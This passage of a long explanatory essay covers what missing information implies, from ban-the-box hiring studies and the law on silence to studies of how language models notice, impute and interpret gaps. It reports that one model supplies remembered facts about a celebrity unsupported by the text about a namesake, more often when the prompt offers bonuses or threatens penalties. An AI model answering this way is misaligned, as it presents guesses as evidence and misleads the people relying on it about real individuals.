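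The inference depended on motives in Young, Madsen and Yousefi's example of the partner accused of an affair, but constraints on what someone can say also matter. Suppose a former employer writes Miller a reference that doesn't mention her honesty. An employer who is free to write anything might praise the honesty of 80% of honest bookkeepers and 10% of dishonest ones. The omission would then be 4.5 times as likely for a dishonest bookkeeper (90% against 20%). If the company's lawyers allow references to state only the dates of employment, the omission is certain whether or not she is honest, so it isn't evidence of either.

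The new owner often doesn't know which kind of employer wrote the reference. If both kinds are equally likely, the omission is 95% likely if the bookkeeper is dishonest and 60% likely if she is honest, a ratio of only about 1.6. If the new owner learned that the employer was following the lawyers' policy, the omission would be equally likely either way. This is one reason to ask why a source is silent before drawing a conclusion about the person.

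### What employers did when they could no longer ask

Many American job applications used to ask people to tick a box if they had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question at the start of hiring, so that employers don't reject people with records without considering them. Employers can still check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City.

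Under these laws, no applicant's form shows whether they have a conviction, so an employer who still wants to avoid people with convictions has to guess from something else. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to have a criminal record, so economists worried that employers would guess from race.

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. The men had distinctly Black or white names, and the study varied whether they had a felony conviction. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the law didn't change their forms. The study measured how the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to remove the box, then subtracted the change over the same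 period at companies that never had one. This removes the effect of anything else that changed the gap at both kinds of company. An earlier version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), describes the comparison in more detail.

Before the laws, employers that asked were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction. White applicants to these companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the companies removed the box, the gap was 43%. Slides by Agan, *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment* (2018), give the callback rates behind these figures:

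| Applicants | Before, with a conviction | Before, without a conviction | After, with no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

When employers could see whether applicants reported a conviction, they responded at similar rates to Black and white applicants who gave the same answer. Once they couldn't, they treated white applicants as if none had a conviction, but their response rate for Black applicants fell between the earlier rates for Black applicants with and without convictions. White men with convictions gained the most from the change, and Black men without convictions did worse than before.

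If employers weighted the two earlier rates by the chance that a Black applicant had a conviction, a callback rate of 10.3% would imply that they put that chance at roughly 57%. The 2016 version cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. The share among young Black men may well be higher than 25%, and callback rates may have changed for other reasons, so the 57% doesn't directly measure employers' beliefs. But it fits Agan and Starr's preferred explanation, which is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race.

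Some of the fictitious applicants also had a one-year gap in employment, and some had a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, instead of a diploma. Either might hint at time in prison, but neither made a significant difference to callbacks.

The experiment provides good evidence about first responses to applications because the researchers controlled what employers saw. It provides less evidence about who gets jobs, since invented applicants can't attend interviews. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) also points out that half of the invented applicants had convictions, while real people with records may mostly apply to companies that don't ask about them. Only 37% of the stores in the experiment had asked about criminal records before the law. Across all employers, average callback rates rose slightly for both Black and white applicants.

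### Did the laws change who had a job?

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment itself. They used the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. After a law took effect, young Black men without a college degree were 3.4 percentage points (about 5.1%) less likely to have a job. Doleac and Hansen's (2018) preprint of the same title, which uses data from 2004 to 2014, defines "young" as 25 to 34. It also estimates a fall of 2.3 points for Hispanic men of the same age and education, though the evidence for that is weaker.

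Some of these men had records and might have benefited, so a fall in employment for the whole group suggests that men without records lost more than men with records gained. In the preprint, the effect was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosier. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have jobs. Doleac and Hansen take this as a sign that employers were trying to avoid people with recent convictions, since a general dislike of Black workers would have hurt the older men too.

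Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect, and perhaps on whether it exists. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the coding of the laws and repeated the analysis. The estimates from the Current Population Survey hardly changed. But they found no significant effect on employment in the American Community Survey, whose much larger sample should have been enough to detect an effect of that size. They could not fully explain why the two surveys gave different results.

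In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the analysis to a period when these laws were spreading quickly. They found no systematic or statistically significant association between the laws and employment among young or older men with little education, in any racial or ethnic group. They suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with criminal records.

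Rose studied the people the laws were meant to help. Using earnings and court records for roughly 300,000 people with convictions in Washington State, he compared people in and around Seattle, which banned the box in 2013, with people elsewhere in the state. The law had a negligible effect on their employment and earnings. Among people leaving prison or jail, Rose could have detected a change in employment of less than one percentage point. Employers may have rejected applicants with records at a later stage. Rose's review also cites another team's finding that employment of people with records fell by 2.4 points after a similar law in Massachusetts.

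Together, the studies provide fairly convincing evidence that some employers used race to guess the missing information when deciding whom to call. It is unclear whether this reduced Black men's overall employment, because results from the two national surveys differ. A change in callbacks might have had little effect on total employment if relatively few employers had used the box, or if applicants who lost one interview found work elsewhere.

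### Should anyone pay a price for silence?

The law professor Scott Peppet warned in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that unravelling threatens privacy. Technology makes it easier for people to prove good things about themselves, such as a clean medical record or a high credit score. Those with the best records disclose them to get better treatment. Others then have to follow so that nobody assumes the worst about them, and disclosure that began as voluntary becomes hard to refuse.

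Suppose again that 1% of applicants have a fraud conviction, and that the rest can get a certificate proving that they don't. The meaning of Miller's silence then depends on what other people do:

| Applicants without a conviction who show a certificate | Chance that a silent applicant has a conviction |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| All | 100% |

Miller behaves the same way in every row. At first she might stay silent because she finds the question intrusive, and her silence would do her little harm. Once nearly everybody else has a certificate, an owner who sees none from her has good statistical grounds to suspect her. A ban on asking doesn't prevent this, because applicants with clean records can volunteer the information.

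The law sometimes limits the use of silence as evidence. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a murder defendant did not testify, and the prosecutor told the jury that he had failed to explain things only he could know. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may suggest that such silence is evidence of guilt, because this would penalise the defendant for using a constitutional right. It also noted that innocent people may avoid testifying because they are timid or nervous. The Court accepted that jurors might still draw the inference on their own.

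The rule is narrow. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the same court noted that the Constitution doesn't forbid such inferences in civil cases. The rule also doesn't bind a private employer who wonders why Miller hasn't answered a question. In England, a 1994 law lets criminal courts draw some inferences from silence, but they can't convict on silence alone.

Critics of such rules object that ignoring informative silence makes decisions less accurate. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the nineteenth century that innocent people want to speak, so a right to silence mainly protects the guilty. In hiring, wrong guesses also hurt people whom the truth would have helped. The Cato Institute's *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, a brief based on Doleac and Hansen's work, argues that more information helps the best candidates avoid discrimination. Their preprint cites a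 study by Abigail Wozniak in which employment of Black workers rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests apparently let people who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from race.

But more accurate information about individuals doesn't always help their group as a whole. The 2016 version of Agan and Starr's paper describes a study by Keith Finlay of states that put criminal records online. Black people without records had better employment outcomes where records were open, but the net effect on young Black men appeared to be negative, presumably because those with records lost more than the others gained. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a society values second chances.

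A ban on adverse inference can also make decisions more accurate. Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein made this argument about criminal suspects in 2000. Suppose that 20 innocent and 80 guilty suspects face questioning, and that the innocent all give true alibis that nobody can confirm. If silence counts as evidence of guilt, the guilty invent alibis too, and only 20% of the alibis are true. If silence carries no penalty, 60 of the guilty might stay silent rather than risk being caught in a lie. Half of the remaining alibis would then be true, and a jury would have more reason to believe an innocent suspect. The argument works only if enough guilty people would rather stay silent than lie. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that nobody can lie, so their theories leave out this possibility.

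Defenders of ban-the-box laws reply that the accuracy argument blames the wrong party. Zatz's *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III* attributes the harm to employers' racial stereotyping, and *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a critique from the workers' advocacy group NELP, calls it racial profiling. Federal law supports them on this point, since it forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race even if a generalisation about the group is accurate. In a 1978 pension case, the Supreme Court applied the same principle to sex and rejected contract terms based on the well-founded prediction that women live longer than men. Agan and Starr note that these rules are hard to enforce. An employer can reject an applicant without giving a reason, and it took thousands of matched applications to reveal the pattern.

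The case for penalising silence is therefore strongest when the owner knows a person has the information and could easily share it. It is much weaker for somebody like Miller, who may have nothing to show. If the owner holds her silence against her anyway, she suffers for it even if she has nothing to hide.

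## Experiments that remove information and watch what models do

Agan and Starr could measure what employers inferred from a missing answer because they had written the applications themselves. Researchers test language models in much the same way. They remove something from a document, a table or a short text about a person and record how the model responds. They usually know what is missing and why because they removed it themselves, whereas nobody knows this about Nora Miller's record.

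To interpret missing information correctly, a model has to detect that something is missing and then infer what its absence means. Most of the experiments test only one of these skills.

### Finding a deleted line

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested noticing in a very simple form. They gave a model an original document and a copy from which they had deleted about a tenth of the content, and asked it to list exactly what was gone. The 4,302 test cases came from three domains:

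- **Poems** of 100 to 1,000 lines, with whole lines deleted. The prompt presented the copy as a student's attempt to recite the poem from memory.
- **Number sequences**, such as 117, 121, 125, 129, with some of the numbers deleted.
- **Pull requests**, which are lists of proposed changes to a computer program, from the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the changed lines were gone.

The score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the lines a model listed that really were missing, and recall is the share of the missing lines that it listed:

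F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model could easily inflate its score if only recall were measured. If 10 lines of a 100-line poem were missing, a model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 only about 18%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a mode that writes out its reasoning first, had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2%. It scored 87.3% on poems and 95.4% on numbers but 30.9% on pull requests, where no model did better than 40%. GPT-4o averaged 42%. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks.

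The models had much less trouble with additions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99%. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored 30.2% on deleted lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that most language models use to connect the parts of a text. Each token has a set of numbers called a key. When the model processes a token, it compares that token with the keys of other tokens and draws mostly on the tokens that match best. The model can find an inserted line by its keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy for the model to match.

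To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | Average F1 without markers | Average F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A row of ten underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the attention explanation but are not strong evidence for it, because a marker also shows where to look and how many lines are missing, which would help a human proofreader too.

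The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several deleted lines in a row are easier because a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted. A single conviction missing from an otherwise full file would therefore be harder to detect.

The 14 models originally tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are now old, and the project's website lists no newer ones. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) published newer scores in *Croissant Tasks*, a paper about making experiments easier to repeat. They had an AI agent rebuild the test and ran it on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers.

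On pull requests, the model scored only 23% or 45%, depending on the prompt, because it listed many lines that were not missing. On average, it named 26 lines with one prompt and 13 with the other, when fewer than four had been deleted. It still found 93% of the deleted lines with one prompt and nearly all of them with the other.

The comparison with the 2025 scores is inexact. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet often stopped following the instructions on long inputs, and its pooled scores were 59% and 71%. Benjelloun and colleagues then split the work into smaller batches and reran the faulty ones. Still, near-perfect scores on poems are hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit of attention, since the newer model presumably uses attention too.

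### Gaps with nothing to compare against

AbsenceBench gives the model the complete original, but the owner of the firm has no complete version of Miller's record to compare with the search results. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overestimate how well models would do without the original. Several studies from 2026 use gaps that are harder to detect, and recent models still miss many of them.

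*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests models that check a doctor's notes against a transcript of the consultation. A good note leaves out most of what people said, so the model has to recognise which omissions matter. In one example, the note recorded an important examination finding twice. The researchers removed the finding entirely from one copy of the note. In another, they removed it from the examination section but left a reference to it in the conclusion. A model that judged each note as a whole passed the original and both altered copies. A system that checked the note for each fact in the transcript, one at a time, identified the missing finding in the copy that omitted it entirely.

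This approach replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones. The owner could likewise ask whether the results include the county's court register, the federal courts and Miller's previous surname. But somebody has to know what belongs on the list. Markers would not help, because anyone able to insert them would already know what was missing.

Models are poor at making such lists themselves. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as the synonyms of a word. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. A more capable model seemed to do better, but largely because it suggested more additions. On lists whose full contents were certain, it found omissions at a rate statistically indistinguishable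 from its false-alarm rate.

Even when asked directly about one specific thing, a model may not notice that it is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 pictures, then asked nine models whether the part was visible.

| | Original pictures correct | Edited pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | At least 94% | 70.1% |
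| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At least 94% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | At least 94% | 46.9% |
| Human annotators | 100% | 97.6% |

When the models were wrong, they more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see. They probably reported what such objects normally have. These results come from pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about text records, though the models are recent.

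### Filling the blanks in a table

A blank cell is easy to see, so researchers can use tables to test what a model does after it has noticed a gap. Replacing blanks with estimates is called imputation. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models from 2025 with six conventional methods. They used 20 public datasets, most of them medical, and nine artificial ones they generated. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values in each dataset.

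They imitated the three missingness mechanisms with simple rules. Under MCAR, every value had the same chance of being deleted. Under MAR, a high value in one column made a blank in another column more likely. Under MNAR, the highest values in a column were the most likely to be deleted, as would happen if the best-paid bookkeepers left out their salaries.

The models received up to 40 rows and 10 columns at a time. The prompt told them to fill in the blanks without running code, giving long explanations or leaving any cell empty. Nothing in the researchers' description suggests that the prompt explained why the values were missing.

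The error measure was the root-mean-square error divided by the column's range, so an error of 0.2 is about a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest values. The table shows averages over the three missing rates.

| Datasets | Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Best language model | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.322 |
| Public | Best conventional method | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.437 |
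| Artificial | Best language model | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Artificial | Best conventional method | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.425 |

MNAR was the hardest mechanism for every method. On the public datasets, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were clearly the best overall, and their errors under MNAR fell slightly as more values went missing. That decrease alone doesn't show that the models had worked out that high values were disappearing.

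The results on the artificial datasets suggest that the models did not recognise this pattern. If they had, they should have adjusted their guesses upwards there too, but they did no better than the conventional methods under MNAR and worse under the other two mechanisms. Mangussi and colleagues think that the models' advantage on public data came from what the models had learned in training. The public datasets include Iris, a set of flower measurements that appears all over the web, so the models may have recalled some values instead of estimating them. The researchers had also chosen these datasets by asking Gemini to name 20, which probably favoured datasets that were in Gemini's training data.

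They see Gemini's near-tie under MNAR on artificial data as a possible sign that language models can detect some pattern in which values are missing, but the difference of 0.003 is far too small to support much. The measure also ignores whether a guess was too high or too low, so it can't show directly whether any model allowed for the missing high values.

Prior exposure did not always help. Two of the public datasets contain records of American defendants, the closest in the study to Miller's case. For each dataset, there were seven combinations of mechanism and missing rate, out of nine, in which no language model beat the conventional methods. Mangussi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of columns, which they had to split between prompts.

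The ban on empty cells forced a model to guess a number for every blank, and the guesses then looked exactly like recorded values. A company that used a language model this way to complete its file on a private individual like Miller could later mistake the guesses for facts about her.

### Tests that a doctor did not order

In the imputation study, a model could do fairly well without accounting for why the values were missing. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2026) uses a task in which the reason matters. Its data are the records of 500 patients admitted to a hospital's coronary care unit as emergencies. A model had to use laboratory tests from the first 48 hours to estimate the risk that the patient would die there.

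Doctors in such a unit order certain tests mainly when they are worried. Ordering a blood lactate test, for example, can indicate that they suspect sepsis. A missing test is therefore some evidence that the doctor was not very concerned. Kobayashi and colleagues checked this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes, and found that its predictions improved when the inputs included which tests were missing.

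They measured this improvement by log-loss. For each patient, log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The score is the average over all patients, and lower is better.

| Probability given to what happened | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. A model that gave every patient a 50% risk would have a log-loss of 0.69, regardless of how many died. Giving the logistic regression information about missing tests reduced its log-loss from 0.579 to 0.518.

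The researchers then compared four prompts for language models:

1. **Dropped:** the record listed only the tests that doctors had ordered.
2. **Marked:** the record also listed the other tests, as "Not measured".
3. **Asked:** the prompt asked the model to analyse why tests were missing and whether their absence might be informative.
4. **Told:** the prompt explained that a missing value reflected a doctor's judgement that the patient was stable. It added, "Use the absence of measurements as a protective signal."

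| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Dropped | Marked | Asked | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (4) | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen-3 (8) | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen-3 (14) | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen-3 (32) | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 |
| MedGemma (27) | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

Marking the missing tests as "Not measured" made little difference on average, although a similar marker had helped a lot in AbsenceBench. The problem was apparently not that the models failed to notice the gaps, since they did react to the marker, but their predictions got better for some patients and worse for others.

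Asking for the reason helped the two smallest models and hurt the other four. Under this prompt, the larger Qwen models tended to raise their risk estimates when they should have lowered them. They may have treated a missing test as a sign of possible hidden danger. MedGemma, a version of Gemma, made the same kind of error despite its extra medical training.

Telling the models what the gaps meant improved all six. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, log-loss fell from 0.533 to 0.426. This is equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 65% instead of 59% every time.

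Kobayashi and colleagues also gave the models examples of other patients to learn from, including their test results and outcomes. With 50 examples and missing tests marked, the smallest model improved from 1.047 to 0.602, but the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. Some predictions became badly overconfident. If a very ill patient resembled people in the examples who had died, a model might predict death with near certainty, even though the patient survived.

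The "told" prompt suggested that patients were stable, so it may have succeeded simply because the models lowered every estimate. If 10% of patients die, a model that gives everyone a 50% risk of death has a log-loss of 0.69. Lowering every estimate to 10% reduces the log-loss to 0.33, even though the model makes no use of the missing tests.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The instruction tended to help the same patients for whom information about missing tests had improved the logistic regression's predictions. But any general reduction in predicted risk would improve the predictions for survivors, which could produce part of that overlap. A better check would be to give the same instruction after shuffling the "Not measured" entries among patients. If the improvement remained, the gaps could not have caused it.

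The study also covers only one kind of hospital unit and one outcome. The prompts left out other information, such as doctors' notes, that might have made the missing tests less informative. All six models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a current commercial model might well infer the doctors' reasons without help. The experiment is good evidence that marking a gap and explaining it can have different effects, but weak evidence about what the best models can now do.

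### A famous name in a silent text

Wang and Song tested how newer models handle missing information about people. They began with 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed in the year to October 2026. For each celebrity they chose up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, such as a changed letter, and one unrelated made-up name. They then put the celebrity's name and each control name into identical texts, so that only the name could explain a difference in the answers.

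Some of the texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity. One described a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and another version only implied the same details, by giving a birth year and mentioning leaking pipes. Other texts gave no occupation, age or country.

The three models recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities. But when a text contradicted a celebrity's real occupation, age or country, none of them ever gave the remembered answer under the standard instructions. For example, if the text described a plumber with a singer's name, they did not answer that the person was a singer.

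The errors described earlier occurred only with the silent texts, and only in GPT-5.6 Luna. When given a celebrity's name, it supplied that celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when given a made-up name, the age 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. The other two models answered "cannot determine" every time.

Wang and Song classify answers by whether the text supports them and whether they are true of the celebrity. Their Sheryl Crow example can illustrate all four combinations:

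| | True of the celebrity | Not true of the celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The text describes a singer, and the model answers "entertainment" | The text describes a plumber, and the model gives a plumber's occupation |
| **Not supported by the text** | The text mentions only a vegetable garden, and the model answers "entertainment" | The text mentions only a vegetable garden, and the model answers "law" |

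Both answers in the top row are valid. Wang and Song call the bottom left a memory shortcut, and the bottom right is an ordinary invention. Of Luna's 359 unsupported answers about occupation, age or country, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. But the text was about somebody else, for whom the same answers would probably be false.

The effect depended on recognition. It was zero for the 14 celebrities Luna had not recognised, though that is a small group. Control names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity led to no unsupported answers, and the near-identical names led to them in about 1% of cases. The risk was greatest for people who share a name with a celebrity who had attracted attention all year. Luna's rate was 30.7 points in those cases, compared with 7.3 when the celebrity had a single month of fame.

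#### Pressure to give an answer

A single extra sentence in the instructions could make the shortcut more common.

| Sentence added | Excess of remembered occupations over made-up names |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0 points |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 points |
| Annotators with low accuracy will lose their place on the project | 25.7 points |
| Each specific answer earns a bonus | 29.3 points |

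The warning about accuracy made the model more likely to go beyond what the text supported, even though it was meant to sound like a demand for care. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives to guess, although here the incentive came from the prompt rather than from the tests developers use to compare models. The other two models were almost unaffected, and none of the added sentences made any model override contradictory text more than 0.1% of the time.

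#### Rating applicants with almost nothing in their file

In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Some notes described only the adoption of a dog or a hobby such as baking bread. Giving the applicant a celebrity's exact name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22.

Before running the main test, Wang and Song set aside 70% of the name groups to check patterns they found in the other 30%. That check confirmed Gemini's increase. Luna's increase was smaller in the set-aside groups, at 0.15 points, and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it remains unconfirmed. An irrelevant sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse, but lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed.

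These effects are small compared with the differences between the models' default ratings. The scale had no option for "cannot determine", so each model had to give a number even when information was missing. For applicants with ordinary names and sparse notes, Claude's average rating was 5.00, Luna's was 4.70 and Gemini's was 1.08. Gemini in effect made the closed-world assumption, treating any qualification the note didn't mention as one the applicant lacked. If Miller's file were nearly empty, an employer's choice of model could matter more to her than any resemblance between her name and a celebrity's.

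#### Two safeguards and their costs

The one-sentence reminder about shared names eliminated Luna's memory shortcuts in these tests. So did masking, which replaced the name with a neutral label before the model read the text. Neither change reduced accuracy on occupation, age or country when the text stated them.

The reminder made Luna more reluctant to use the pronouns in the text, and its accuracy on stated gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Masking raised accuracy to 100% for all three models, because they could no longer guess gender from the first name.

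Developers can also run each text twice, with and without the name, and look for differences. This doubles the number of runs but needs no answer key. The method flagged 12.5% of Luna's answers and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of supported answers for any model.

Masking is harder to use for the owner's question about Miller. Searching for her requires her name, and the name is also part of the evidence about whether a report concerns her or a namesake. Software could perhaps search by name and then mask the name in each page, so that the model had to compare the person's town, age and employer with Miller's. Wang and Song did not test this.

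Their results also provide little evidence about confusion between two private individuals. The shortcut required a name that the model recognised, so a model relying on memory is unlikely to confuse two obscure bookkeepers in this way. Search results that describe both women are a more likely source of error.

The study is also limited because the researchers collected only one answer to each prompt and used short, artificial texts. They counted a shortcut only when an answer exactly matched the recorded facts about the celebrity, so the true rate of unsupported answers may be somewhat higher.

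### Supplying the reason for a gap

The hospital and celebrity experiments both suggest that models can use an explanation they do not reliably come up with themselves. The hospital prompt explained why doctors leave out tests, and the celebrity prompt explained that a familiar name might belong to an unfamiliar person. Each explanation took a sentence or two and improved the answers of the models that needed it. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the silent texts correctly without a reminder, and the hospital evidence comes from small, older models.

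If a model needs the prompt to explain why information is missing, its answer depends on whether that explanation is correct. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a patient who copies only part of a blood test into a chatbot. The other values are missing because the patient left them out, so a model that still treated their absence as a sign of a doctor's confidence could dangerously reassure the patient. Neither experiment tested whether a model would reject a false explanation.

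The owner could make the same mistake by instructing a chatbot to treat a missing conviction as a good sign. In the earlier example, an empty result from the court register was fairly strong evidence of no conviction, while an empty web search was almost worthless. A useful instruction would have to include the share of convictions each source finds, for instance 90% for the register and 5% for the web search. It would also need the rate of false matches, since either source can return another Nora Miller's conviction.

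## Tests of confidence and abstention methods on obscure and private people

A prompt can explain why information about a person is missing only if somebody has found out the reason. Nobody has done that for Nora Miller, so a chatbot asked about her has to rely on more general methods. These methods estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, and the model abstains when the estimate is too low. Most tests of the methods use questions with published answers, so it is hard to tell how well they protect people nobody has published anything about.

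### Asking once and asking ten times

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The owner could ask for Miller's date of birth and add, "How confident are you, from 0% to 100%?" The software then withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below a cut-off such as 80%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier research, stated confidence had limited accuracy and carried over poorly to new kinds of question. It also cites a study in which larger models, given the right prompt, judged their own accuracy better than smaller ones did.

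Unknown names are a hard case for this method. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, whether it was sure it knew various basketball players, films, cities and songs. It leaned towards "yes" even for names where it had got every tested fact wrong. Wang and Song's tests with made-up names show that current models still sometimes make this mistake.

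A developer can instead ignore the model's opinion of itself and check whether it repeats its answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing Miller's birthday will often give a different date in each new conversation. Two numbers describe the result:

agreement = share of the answers that match the most common one

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers that gave a particular date, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero if every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out.

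| Ten answers to "When was Nora Miller born?" | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The same date every time | 1.0 | 0 |
| One date five times, another five times | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| One date five times, five other dates once each | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Ten different dates | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Only entropy distinguishes the two middle rows. Their agreement is the same, but the model's answers are split between two dates in one and among six in the other.

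A simple program would count "15 June" and "June 15th" as different answers. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the software calculates entropy over the groups. This also makes the method usable for longer replies. If five answers to "Who is Nora Miller?" describe a swimmer and five describe a novelist, the entropy is high, which suggests that the model may be mixing up namesakes. But if the novelist is better known and the model describes her all ten times, the entropy is zero and gives no sign that the swimmer exists.

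### Repeated answers as guesses at missing text

In multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book, statisticians fill each blank in a table several times with different plausible values and repeat the analysis each time. The results vary more when the missing values matter more to the analysis. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, applies the same idea to a language model's repeated answers and proposes that they should vary more when more information is missing.

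The test used 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, with one question for each paragraph. The model, gpt-4o-mini, gave ten short answers to each question with each of five amounts of text: the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and no paragraph.

Accuracy fell much faster than agreement as the text disappeared. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy dropped to 0.05 while agreement was still 0.52. About half of the answers to a typical question matched each other, though almost none were right. This subset somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because van Buuren selected the questions partly for their large drop in accuracy. A developer who required 90% agreement would also have rejected many of the wrong answers.

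Entropy predicted accuracy modestly better than agreement did. Across all 400 questions, with half of each paragraph in place, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 19%.

Neither measure can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. For 41 of the 400 questions (10.2%), the model was right with the paragraph but gave the same wrong answer ten times without it. For another 54, it gave the same right answer with or without the paragraph, presumably from memory. Without the paragraph, the model's answers to each of these 95 questions agreed perfectly, but they were wrong for 43% of the questions.

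One of the 41 questions asked what "AFC" stands for. The paragraph was about American football, so the right answer was the American Football Conference. Without the paragraph, the model kept giving the Asian football body with the same initials. A person's name can cause the same error, since ten answers about Miller might all give the birthday of a better-known Nora Miller. Repeating the question would not reveal such an error, because the answer is the same every time. The model was small and is now old, so the 10.2% should not be taken as the rate for a current one.

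van Buuren also suggests measuring how much a text settles the question:

resolution ratio = (entropy without the text − entropy with the text) / entropy without the text

The full paragraphs removed about 80% of the entropy. A chatbot could use this ratio to test its search results, since a ratio near zero would mean the results had hardly changed its answers. A high ratio is harder to interpret, because a page about the wrong Nora Miller could change ten different birthdays into ten identical ones, which would give the highest possible ratio, 1.

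The owner's question about a conviction causes a different problem, because "no" is so likely from the start. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers "yes" with exactly the probability of a conviction. With the invented figures from the earlier example, all ten of its answers would be "no" in 90% of cases before any search, 91% after an empty web search and 99% after an empty search of the court register. In most cases, agreement would be 1 and entropy 0 whether the model had strong evidence, weak evidence or none. It would take hundreds of answers to distinguish an empty register search from an empty web search, and real models are not that well calibrated.

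The study also removed text in only one way, by cutting off the end of the paragraph regardless of what the missing words said. Van Buuren leaves the standard missing-data mechanisms, including deliberate omission, to future work.

### How a model registers a familiar name

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more direct measure inside the model. As a model reads a name, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, breaks that list into thousands of signals, most of which are off at any moment. Researchers can then check which signals turn on for which names.

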